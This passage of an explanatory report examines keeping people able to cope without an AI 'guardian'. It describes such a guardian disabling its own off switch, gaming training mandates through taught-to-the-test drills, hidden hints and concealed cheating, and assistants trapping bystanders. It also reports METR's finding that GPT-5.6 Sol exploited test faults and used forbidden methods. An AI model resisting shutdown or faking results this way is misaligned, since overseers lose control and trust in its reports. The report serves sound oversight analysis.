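The sum covers all the people, and ξ sets how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a *P* of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, *P* is only 0.91, although the total is still 6 bits. Another formula combines *P* over time, penalising plans with uncertain results and periods when people have little power.

This suits the intrinsic argument for self-sufficiency, because a population of thirty powerful operators and 19,970 helpless neighbours would score badly. But the protection for each person depends on ξ. When ξ is 1, a gain by one other person can never justify taking away somebody's last choice between two options, but gains by several people could. By the paper's formula, protecting one resident against any gains by the other 19,999 would require a ξ of about 14.3. Nobody has tested how a machine would behave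 with ξ set that high.

The theory also predicts how such a machine would treat its own off switch. In a simplified case with a pause button and a destroy button, it usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are likely to press it often or they rely heavily on the machine. In one calculation, where a person has a power of 100 with the machine and 90 without it, the machine leaves the pause button on only if the chance of a press at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. According to the paper's approximation, this limit shrinks in proportion as the gap between the two levels of power grows. A guardian with this goal would therefore be more likely to block practice weeks as people became more dependent and needed the practice more.

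### Helping one person at another's expense

Empowering one person can also reduce somebody else's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

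| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant pushed boxes towards the square the bystander wanted, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the square itself. In other layouts it left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing her did nothing for the user. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when she moved near the user. The choice between the two goals made a statistically significant difference only in the bottom two rows, where the assistant could do the most. A guardian could do far more than any of these assistants, so the wording of its goal would probably matter even more.

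In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant increase the combined empowerment of both people. This made the bystander more powerful in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original goal had harmed her, and made no significant difference to her in the rest. The user did significantly worse. A town would face a similar conflict, because a crew that can run the waterworks by hand can also cut off its neighbours' water.

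These results come from tiny grids, with simulated people and a measure that covered only three steps ahead. They are also hard to apply to self-sufficiency because the mandate requires a comparison with no assistant, and these results use a comparison with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which may trap people or free them by accident.

### Power with the guardian switched off

The measures from all three groups include power that people have only while the AI is running. In the landing game, the player and the copilot control the same craft, so the measure covers what they can do together. Yang and colleagues calculate each person's empowerment assuming that the assistant keeps acting, and Heitzig and Potham make the same assumption when they estimate a person's chance of reaching each goal.

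An example invented for this report shows why this matters. A resident can bring about 10 different outcomes with the guardian's help and 2 without it. The guardian can leave things as they are, do more for her, or train her. If it does more for her, she can reach 12 outcomes with its help but only 1 without it. If it trains her, she has less time to use its services, so she can reach only 9 outcomes with its help but 6 without it. She can bring about each of these outcomes with certainty, so her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes.

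| What the guardian does | Outcomes with it | Outcomes without it | Power with it on | Power with it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves things as they are | 10 | 2 | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Does more for her | 12 | 1 | 3.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Trains her | 9 | 6 | 3.17 bits | 2.58 bits |

Suppose a guardian tries to maximise a person's power. If it calculates that power assuming that it is switched on, the best of its three options is to do more for her and the worst is to train her. If it assumes that it is switched off, training her is the best option and doing more for her is the worst.

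Maximising only the second figure would also be a mistake, because helping people would not raise the guardian's score. It might let a patient die while it trained a surgeon. One compromise is a weighted average of the two figures, with a weight of *q* on her power without the guardian and 1 − *q* on her power with it. In the example, the guardian then chooses training only if *q* is above about 14%. The guardian could instead average the reciprocals of the outcome numbers (1/12, 1/9 and so on) and prefer the lowest average. This makes helplessness count for more, as Heitzig and Potham's measures do, and the guardian then chooses training once *q* is above about 3%.

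The natural choice for *q* is the share of the future that people will spend without the guardian. If the guardian has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and engineers can restart it within weeks, this share is tiny and the guardian would not train her. If the failure is permanent, the result depends on how much the guardian discounts the future. At a discount rate of 0.5% a year, it would give about 17% of the total weight to the time after its failure, so it would train her under either version. At 5%, it would give that time only about 2% and would train her under neither.

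Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar in an appendix to their 2026 paper. To keep people from depending too much on the machine, its designers would make it plan as if it might stop working at any step. They would set the chance of this higher than the machine's discount rate. If the failure is permanent, the time after it then gets roughly half the weight or more in the machine's planning. In another version, the machine must plan as if it might become corrupted and work against human power. This would give it a reason to keep people able to resist it, as well as able to manage without it. Neither version has been tested in an experiment.

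A minimum may be safer than an average. The town could require that people always be able to bring about certain outcomes without the guardian, and let the guardian help freely beyond that. In the example, a minimum of 6 unaided outcomes would rule out everything except training. Heitzig and Potham consider a related rule that would let the machine help its user only in ways that aren't expected to reduce humanity's long-term power. Their measure of power still counts the machine's help, but designers could calculate it with the machine off. Heitzig and Potham also warn that such limits can become impossible to meet. If an epidemic killed the whole water crew, for instance, the guardian would break the rule whatever it did, so the rule would have to allow time for recovery.

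The people writing the goal would also have to define "off" by specifying how long the guardian is absent and which other machines have stopped with it. If the calculation covered only the first week, a town with full tanks and a year's grain would look self-sufficient. If the calculation had a spare guardian take over, it would leave out failures that stop both at once.

They would also have to decide which outcomes count. Being able to fold paper into a hundred shapes counts as a hundred outcomes, while being able to supply clean water may count as only one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts their measure, and they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That makes the list less arbitrary but gives clean water no special importance. A short list of outcomes that keep people alive would suit the insurance argument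 better, although somebody would have to update it, as with any fixed rule.

### Guidance for today's assistants

Developers already give AI systems instructions about dependence in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide it, but the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gained a section in October 2025 that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That section is more about people's relationships with one another than their skills.

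Guidance written in ordinary language can cover cases that no formula anticipates, and a capable model can tell a pupil from a busy professional. But the guidance works only as well as the model applies it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by scoring assistants' replies to simulated users on six kinds of behaviour, including whether the assistants encourage learning. It found low to moderate support for human agency overall, with large differences between developers. Because the benchmark grades only the replies, it can't measure what users can later do alone.

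Anthropic's test of reflection is close to Russell's idea of learning what people want, and it has the same weakness if people come to prefer dependence even after reflecting on it. It also applies to one person at a time. A resident who asks for a chlorine dose would probably be happy, on reflection, to get the figure without a lesson, and so would each of her neighbours. An assistant could follow the guidance in all 20,000 cases and still leave the town with nobody who could work out the dose.

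## Could the guardian comply on paper and leave people helpless?

Hollow compliance means meeting the mandate's wording or measured targets while people remain unable to cope without the guardian. In the town of 20,000, the records might show a full waterworks crew, a drill every month and a pass rate of 95%, yet the taps could run dry a few days after the guardian failed. To discover the problem before then, the residents would need a test that the guardian had no easier way to pass than by actually teaching people.

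### Passing without learning

The guardian could teach to a known test. Suppose the water plant can go wrong in 200 ways and the yearly test always uses the same five. If the guardian drilled the crew in those five, the whole crew would pass but might be unable to trace the other 195 faults.

The guardian could also teach skills that are easy or useless. Suppose the mandate requires a certain number of certificates. If teaching someone to trace faults takes 400 hours and teaching someone to bandage a wrist takes two, the guardian could issue 200 bandaging certificates in the time it takes to train one fault-finder.

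The guardian could meet a drill requirement with drills that are too easy. It might announce each one a month ahead, hold it when the tanks are full, and break only things the crew has repaired before. The drill would still count, because the crew really would be running the plant.

Quiet help during a test is harder to spot. The guardian could make one gauge slightly brighter than the rest instead of naming the faulty valve, or ease the pressure so that a fault develops slowly enough for the crew to catch it. The crew might believe it had worked alone.

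Finally, the guardian could train only the people who would pass anyway. That is partly sensible for a waterworks crew of thirty, but it defeats the purpose if the duty covers everyone, or if the guardian keeps presenting the same thirty people as they grow old.

The guardian could do all of this without ill will. If its main goal is to keep people safe, training is a risk because learners make mistakes. Suppose full training takes 400 hours per person and preparing for the known test takes 40. A guardian told to reach a given pass rate with the least risk and effort would choose the 40 hours. It might announce the change as an improvement because it would save each trainee 360 hours.

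### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to measures of every kind. Once somebody has a reason to raise a number for its own sake, the number becomes a worse guide to what it used to measure.

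Campbell's law, from the American social psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people base decisions on a number, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. People often confuse it with Goodhart's law, according to the reference entry *Campbell's Law*. In the town's case, Goodhart's law implies that the pass rate would stop showing the residents how skilled their crew is, while Campbell's law implies that the training itself could get worse, because the crew would spend its time on the five test faults instead of learning how the plant works.

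### Inflated scores in American schools

Researchers can check for inflated school results by giving pupils a second test that nobody has prepared them for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports such a check in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986 and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in randomly chosen classrooms at 36 schools.

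The maths scores below are in grade equivalents. A score of 4.2, for example, is typical of a pupil two months into fourth grade.

| Year | Test | Had schools prepared for it? | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test | Hardly | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test | No longer | 3.83 |

The official results suggest that pupils did worse for a while and then recovered. On the old test, though, they were about four months behind the pupils of 1986. After adjusting for the new test's more recent and harder norms, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months. Five schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one.

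Lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably doesn't explain the gap. To check, Koretz and his team gave about 135 pupils another version of the official test a few weeks after the real one, and the scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month of schooling. This result is awkward for a mandate, because the inflation showed up only on a different test, not on fresh questions of the same kind.

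Reading results were less consistent. Schools had slipped by about four months on the old test since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. The study covers only one grade in one district, which the researchers had promised not to name. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes that high stakes inflate scores, criticizes the study for this and calls the evidence thin. The title refers to the "Lake Wobegon effect", the 1980s finding that almost every American state reported above-average scores.

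The objection has some force against evidence from a single anonymous district, but later comparisons used named states. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with little at stake for schools. Koretz called the state gains "bogus" in Education Week (2008). Kentucky's teachers partly agreed in a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). They attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

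A much larger comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), found a smaller effect. From 2009 to 2024, it estimates, trends on state tests exceeded trends on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, which is like moving an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Teaching to the test and cheating could both contribute to this gap, but so could innocent differences in what the tests cover. State tests and NAEP also give fairly similar pictures of which states are improving, so the state tests still contain real information. Testing a town's crew would therefore still be useful, though the official pass rate probably overstates the crew's ability.

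### Teachers who changed the answers

Some teachers go further and cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly test from 1993 to 2000. They searched for classes where scores jumped one year and then fell or made unusually small gains the next, and where the answer sheets contained odd patterns, such as the same run of answers from many pupils or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed easy ones.

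Either feature can arise by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often the two would occur together in honest classes and counted the excess. They found serious cheating in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4 to 5% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, because the method misses teachers who allow extra time or alter the answer sheets carefully.

Cheating also increased with the incentive to cheat. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools with low reading scores on probation and to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils, but not in average or better classes. People seem especially likely to cheat when they can't reach a target honestly. If the town demanded fault-finding skills that its residents couldn't realistically learn in the time allowed, the guardian would have a similar reason to fake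 the results.

Chicago then let the two economists help choose about 120 classes for retesting (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Specially trained staff gave the classes another version of the test three or four weeks later and guarded the answer sheets. Scores fell sharply in the suspicious-looking classes. They held up in randomly chosen classes and in classes with large gains but normal answer patterns, whose teachers had apparently just taught well.

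This is encouraging because outside examiners could tell good teaching from cheating. But the retest used the same kind of exam, and in Koretz's district that kind of exam would not have revealed teaching to the test. A town would need both outside examiners and unfamiliar tasks.

### An AI model that pursued the score

AI systems already show some of the same behaviour. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

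The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task forbade. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of such cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
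| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the behaviour may be avoidable. OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and of made-up research results in its own report on the model, which R&D World quotes.

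GPT-5.6 Sol was taking the test itself, whereas a guardian would be preparing other people for one, more like the teachers in Chicago. The evidence also comes from one model, and a guardian's designers would presumably have worked hard to remove the tendency to cheat. But the model shows that an AI capable of a great deal of honest work can still take a forbidden route to a higher score.

The town would also run into METR's counting problem. Suppose the crew meets 20 faults during a year of drills. It repairs 11 alone, fails to repair three, and repairs six after something that may have been a hint. Its success rate is 55% if those six repairs count as failures, 85% if they count as successes, and 79% if the examiners leave them out. The guardian is most likely to help with the hardest faults, so leaving those cases out would make the crew's record cover mainly the easy ones. METR had the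 same problem when it discarded the attempts that involved cheating and was left without data for several of the longest tasks. Counting any suspected help as failure may underrate the crew, but it is safer for the town.

### A test that is harder to fake

Each way of complying only on paper suggests a precaution. If examiners choose people at random, the guardian can't put forward only its best pupils. If nobody has seen the tasks before, drilling people on a few answers gains little. Disconnecting the guardian during the test prevents it from secretly helping, and outside examiners have less reason to be lenient with the crew. People would also have to choose which skills are tested, because the guardian might otherwise test only a basic one, such as bandaging.

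Suppose the mandate requires most adults to be able to make river water safe to drink at home. Examiners test 20 adults chosen at random, and the town passes if at least 16 succeed. If a share *p* of all adults have the skill, the chance that exactly *k* of the 20 succeed is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 20. The town's chance of passing is the sum of these chances for *k* = 16 through 20.

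| Adults who have the skill | Chance that the town passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.6% |

The test reliably distinguishes a well-trained town from a half-trained one, but a town that is 70% trained would pass about one year in four. If the test sampled 100 adults and required 80 to pass, that town would pass only about 2% of the time, while a town that is 90% trained would almost always pass.

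These figures are valid only if the precautions are followed. If half the adults have the skill and the guardian secretly helps half of those who would have failed to pass, the success rate rises to 75% and the town's chance of passing the smaller test rises from 0.6% to 41%. If the guardian picks the 20 people, the test is worthless, because the guardian can pick only people who have the skill. Even if only 1% of 16,000 adults had it, there would be 160 to choose from.

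The draw also has to include everyone. In Chicago, the scores of some special education and bilingual pupils didn't count towards the official results, so teachers had less to gain from them. Jacob and Levitt found less cheating in classes with more of these pupils. Similarly, a guardian allowed to excuse residents who were old, ill or busy would have little reason to teach them.

Testing people on unseen tasks matters most for a skill as varied as fault-finding. Koretz notes in another Education Week piece (2008) that nobody can inflate scores without knowing something about the coming test's content, format, style or scoring. Suppose a crew must solve five faults that examiners draw at random from the plant's 200. A crew that knows only 40 faults has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing. To give it a 90% chance, the guardian would have to teach about 196 of the 200. The easiest way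 to pass would then be almost the same as learning the job, so it would matter little if the guardian cared only about the score.

Outside examiners can also show how much help people are quietly getting. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* describes an Italian policy that sent external examiners to randomly chosen schools and classes, which let researchers compare exams with and without them. Towns could likewise send outside examiners to randomly chosen crews. If those crews passed much less often than the rest, someone would have been helping the rest.

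In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) recommends attainable targets, several measures instead of one, and a larger role for professional judgement. At the waterworks, that judgement might come from an experienced operator from another town, who would spend a week with the crew and say whether she would trust them. Her opinion would be less exact than a pass rate, but the guardian couldn't prepare the crew for her visit as easily as for a test.

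### Examiners who depend on the guardian

An operator from another town would probably have learned her job from the same guardian. If the guardian had never taught anyone about a kind of fault, she wouldn't know to test for it, and the list of 200 faults would leave it out. She may also use instruments that the guardian made. If a chlorine meter always showed a safe level, the crew and the examiner would think the water was safe while it made people ill. If the guardian runs the computer that draws the names and tasks, it can know them in advance or choose them.

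METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a mild form of this dependence. OpenAI supplied the access and some of the information, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR understood that the review was about confidential material and says the review didn't change its conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still had its own staff, its own tasks and results from other models to compare, all of which the town's examiners might lack after a few generations under a guardian.

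If examiners caught the guardian giving hints once and never again, they couldn't tell from the drills alone whether it had stopped or had become more careful. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, since this suggested that worse tendencies would show up too. If future models seemed much cleaner, METR would similarly worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

Several remedies that work on teachers would therefore fail against a guardian. Statistical searches for cheating need records that the cheat can't rewrite, and when Jacob and Levitt planted moderate cheating in real data, their method missed many cases. A guardian could hide its cheating far better than a careful teacher. If it built the simulator, it could make every simulated fault as easy as it chose. A second AI examiner would add little if the guardian had designed or trained it. Even a low-stakes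 test like NAEP would lose much of its value. NAEP is useful because teachers gain little from raising scores on it, but a guardian would have a reason to influence the results if it knew the residents would act on them.

Remedies are more reliable when people can check them by hand and eye. Residents can select names by drawing numbered balls from a drum on the morning of the test. They can disconnect the guardian by pulling a plug or removing a length of cable, although they would also have to remove any radio link or hidden controller. They can check a chlorine meter, whoever made it, against samples they have mixed themselves to a known strength, and reject it if it gives the same reading for plain water and a strong dose.

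Crews can also invent faults for one another. One crew spends a day safely disabling something at a neighbouring plant, and the crew there has to find the fault. The guardian may well guess what they will choose, but it would have to teach widely to prepare everyone for the faults another crew might invent. But people can set only the faults they can imagine.

All of these checks need people who already understand water treatment, so the duty to reserve tasks should cover examining as well as operating. Some people would have to write tests, calibrate instruments and keep paper records from the start, while examiners who had learned the work without the guardian were still available. If a town waited until it distrusted the guardian, it might have nobody left who could write a test.

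### Rehearsing the guardian's absence

Switching the guardian off everywhere for a few months would be the most convincing test, but it would also remove everyone's protection from catastrophe. If people turned out to be helpless, the test would be a disaster. So people would have to test their self-sufficiency one part at a time.

Testing water, power, food and medicine separately can overstate how well people would cope without the guardian. If each crew has a 90% chance of coping and their failures are unrelated, all four cope only 66% of the time. But the services depend on one another. A water crew may pass every test while the guardian supplies electricity for its pumps, then lose power in a real failure because the power crew relied on the guardian's transport for spare parts.

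Cutting off all the guardian's services in one town for a week would reveal many of these links, and neighbouring towns could stand by to help. The test would still be easier than a real failure, because the neighbours would need help too if the guardian failed everywhere, and a week is too short to use up the grain or show whether anyone can bring in a harvest. Longer rehearsals would show more but put the townspeople at greater risk.

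Rehearsing in one town at a time may be enough to expose widespread neglect, provided people choose the town by lot and at short notice. Suppose the guardian has properly trained only half the towns in a region, and an untrained town always fails. With one rehearsal a year, the chance of testing an untrained town would be 50% in any given year and about 97% over five years. Nobody could punish the guardian for the result, but the residents would learn, while the water was still running, that they had to start teaching one another.

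## May people be made to practise when they would rather delegate?

A resident who learns that her town couldn't cope without the guardian may still not want to spend weeks learning to run a pump. The mandate binds only the guardian, which can't train people who stay away. If too few people volunteer, the town must either make practice mandatory or go without a skill reserve.

### The right to hand over a task

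Suppose a composer wants to spend her life on music, and lets the guardian do her cooking, her accounts and everything else. She is still running her own life, because that includes deciding what to leave to others, as people did with cooks and accountants long before AI. If the town puts her on the waterworks crew for one week in four, she loses 13 weeks a year of the work she has chosen, or ten full years over a working life of 40. The town would be overruling her about how to live in order to keep her self-reliant.

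The classic basis for this objection is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. Her own good is a reason to advise her or argue with her, but not to force her. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that a passer-by knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let the passer-by pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by may only warn him. Relying on a guardian that will probably keep working is like crossing the risky bridge. By Mill's rule, the town should tell the composer the odds and leave the decision to her.

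Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will promote their welfare, interests or values. Compulsory practice meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the last depends on the town's reason. If the town wants the composer on the crew because it is short of operators, it isn't being paternalistic, though it may still be wrong. If it wants her there because it thinks pump work would be good for her, it is. Most towns would probably claim both reasons. One test is whether the town would still make her practise if it had all the volunteers it needed.

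In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) give a formal account of when an AI system really assists somebody. On their view, the system must fill a gap in what a person can do, and filling it must help her pursue projects that contribute to her freedom or wellbeing. Otherwise the help may turn into unjustified paternalism. The composer's ignorance of pumps looks like a gap she has no reason to fill. But London and Heidari also give everyone a claim to a basic minimum, which might include being able to stay alive if the guardian fails.

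The duty to hold back help is harder to classify. Mill thought governments should leave some work to citizens, such as sitting on juries and running local affairs, even if officials would do it better, because it trains the citizens' judgement. He said these were not questions of liberty, since the government was only declining to help. Similarly, a guardian that leaves the waterworks to volunteers restrains nobody. But people in Mill's England could hire someone else when the government wouldn't help. If the guardian refuses to mend the composer's tap and also stops every other machine from mending it, it restrains her as well as declining to help.

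### Harm to others

The town can answer that it requires practice to protect other people, not for the composer's own good. If everybody delegates everything and the guardian fails, the dead will include children who never had a say. Mill thought society could rightly make people do some things for others' benefit, such as giving evidence in court and bearing a fair share of the common defence or of other joint work their society needs. A skill reserve seems to be joint work of this kind.

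But this justifies compulsion only while the town is short of volunteers. Under the insurance argument, the waterworks needs only thirty operators, about one in 530 of the town's 16,000 adults. If a reserve for water, food, medicine and electricity took up 1% of the labour of 10,000 workers, and each member served one week in four, it would need 400 people, or one adult in 40. A skill may need more learners than one town has to last for centuries, but crews in many towns could provide them together without raising the share of adults who serve. Once enough people have volunteered, the composer's refusal harms nobody, just as most people today do no harm by not becoming firefighters.

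The intrinsic argument applies to all 16,000 adults, but it concerns their own good, so forcing them to practise for that reason would be paternalism by Dworkin's definition. Force would also defeat the purpose, since a composer whom the town forces to run a pump isn't steering her own life.

Mill called it tyranny to punish idleness, except in people who break a contract or receive support from the public. People usually object to idleness because others have to work to support the idle. A guardian supports everybody, which might seem to bring the whole population under Mill's exception, but the composer's neighbours don't have to do any of the guardian's work.

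### A choice nobody can take back

Mill defended free choice but made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. Such a person gives up all his later choices in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill wrote that freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". If total dependence on a guardian were equally irreversible, a town might be entitled to prevent it.

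One person can usually reverse a decision to delegate. The composer can change her mind at 50 and take lessons. But if the whole town lets a skill die out and the guardian then fails, nobody can reverse the decision, not even residents who never agreed with it. The slavery argument therefore applies much better to the town's choice to lose a skill than to any one resident's choice not to learn it.

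Mill's remedy is also milder than compulsion. The law refuses to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, but it doesn't make him practise being free. By analogy, no handover to the guardian should be binding. The guardian would have to give back any task on request and teach people how to do it, but the residents would have no new duty.

Dworkin reads the slavery argument more broadly, as a case for limiting someone's autonomy now to protect it in the long run. In a separate article, Dworkin argues against Mill that interfering with people for their own good can be justified in a significant range of cases. This might support a short compulsory course in making water safe to drink, because it takes little time and could save the composer's life. It gives much weaker support to ten years of shifts, which would take away much of the freedom they were meant to protect.

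### Preferences that dependence has shaped

People born under a guardian may want to delegate because they have never done anything else. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes work suggesting that passive reliance on AI can become normal through repetition, with possible effects on judgement and autonomy. If dependence creates the wish to delegate, perhaps the town should give that wish less weight.

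But upbringing shapes every preference, including a preference for self-reliance. Someone allowed to dismiss a wish because of its origin could dismiss almost any wish she dislikes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also point out that people can do worse without a useful tool even if the tool hasn't harmed them. For example, someone who can't read without her glasses hasn't lost anything by wearing them.

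A fairer response would be to have residents try both, by spending a month with the crew before they choose. If they still wanted to delegate afterwards, that wish would be hard to dismiss. But the month would be compulsory, so it would be easier to justify for 16-year-olds than for 40-year-olds.

### Children and the open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. As *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains, he separated a child's rights to food, shelter and protection from her "rights-in-trust", the adult freedoms that others must protect until she can use them. A baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to walk. Adults must protect these rights partly from the child herself, because she may hate arithmetic now but need it when she is 30.

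A child who reached adulthood unable to read, count or find anything out without the guardian would have lost many choices before she could make them. Feinberg's argument therefore supports compulsory schooling under a guardian, but only until she grows up, because the freedoms are then hers, including the freedom to forget everything she learned. Unused skills fade, so schooling would give the town adults who could relearn fairly quickly, but not a crew ready for tonight.

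An open future cannot include every skill, because time spent learning about pumps leaves less time for the violin. The open-future argument works best for skills that help people learn many others, such as reading and arithmetic.

Mill proposed a similar division. Children would take a public examination every year to ensure that they acquired and retained a minimum of general knowledge, and a father whose child failed might have to pay a fine. Everything beyond the minimum would be voluntary. Mill wanted the state to require education but not to direct most of it, because he feared that a general state education would make people alike. One guardian teaching every child would be an extreme case of such an education. The town could set the examination and let children prepare for it with neighbours, parents and books as well as with the guardian.

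### What a person decides and what she wants

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should at first be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Somebody who knew where the diamond was could tell Fred, let him look, hand him box B, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

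A resident who delegates everything because she believes the guardian can't fail is in Fred's position. If the guardian has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, she has about a 6% chance of living through a failure during 60 years of adult life. Once she hears this, she may ask for lessons. If she doesn't ask, the town may be tempted to decide that she would want them if she thought harder.

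Yudkowsky warned human helpers against that step because people are bad at working out one another's deeper wishes and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thought a human helper should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He noted that society makes an exception for parents and children, and he thought different precautions apply to a machine that could examine Fred's mind. He also didn't think giving Fred a genie would count as helping him if the genie warned him about a deadly wish but granted it when he insisted.

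So the warning doesn't apply directly to a guardian, but it does apply to the people who write its mandate, since they can't read minds either. If the guardian announced that the composer's true wish was to run a pump, no resident could check whether that was true.

Dworkin's distinction between weak and strong paternalism supports a similar conclusion. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that would defeat their own ends, so he might make a resident attend practice if she wants to be able to survive a failure but keeps skipping it. Only a strong paternalist would overrule a resident who knows the odds of a failure and would rather write music, because skipping practice doesn't defeat her own ends.

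### Training people or preventing a loss

In the same essay, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should need more agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to keep it out of one. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

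Requiring every adult to spend one week in four at the waterworks would steer everyone into one way of life, so it would need very wide agreement. A rule that the town must never lose its last competent operators prevents a loss and leaves most people free to live as they like. The guardian could do much of what the second rule requires without compelling anybody, by offering lessons, keeping the plant simple enough to run by hand, and warning the town when the crew became too small.

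The contrast is less sharp in practice. People under a guardian lose skills by default, so somebody has to practise year after year to prevent the loss. If the town ran out of volunteers, it could obey the second rule only by making particular people serve. Yudkowsky also thought that avoiding a wide range of futures takes more agreement than avoiding a narrow one. People might forget how to run a waterworks in most futures with a guardian, so preventing this could take broad agreement.

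In his view, a vote wouldn't settle the matter, because how strongly people feel also counts. He writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. A committed minority could therefore preserve a skill even if most people mildly preferred not to think about it, but a minority that hated compulsory practice could also block it.

Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that demanding so much agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design. He therefore reclassified these rules as ones that people might choose for a world they wanted to live in, and a town could still adopt them on that basis.

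### What people would hand over today

We have some evidence of what people currently decide, but not of what they would want after reflection. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They described 45 tasks from nine areas of life and asked how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person judged one task from each area, which produced 2,601 answers.

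| Area | Wanted the AI to do none of it | Wanted the AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Most answers fell between the extremes. People who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how it should work, and about 66% of their usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues call this a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while people stay involved or keep the final decision. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say, so the survey is stronger evidence that people want to work on a task with AI than that they want control of it.

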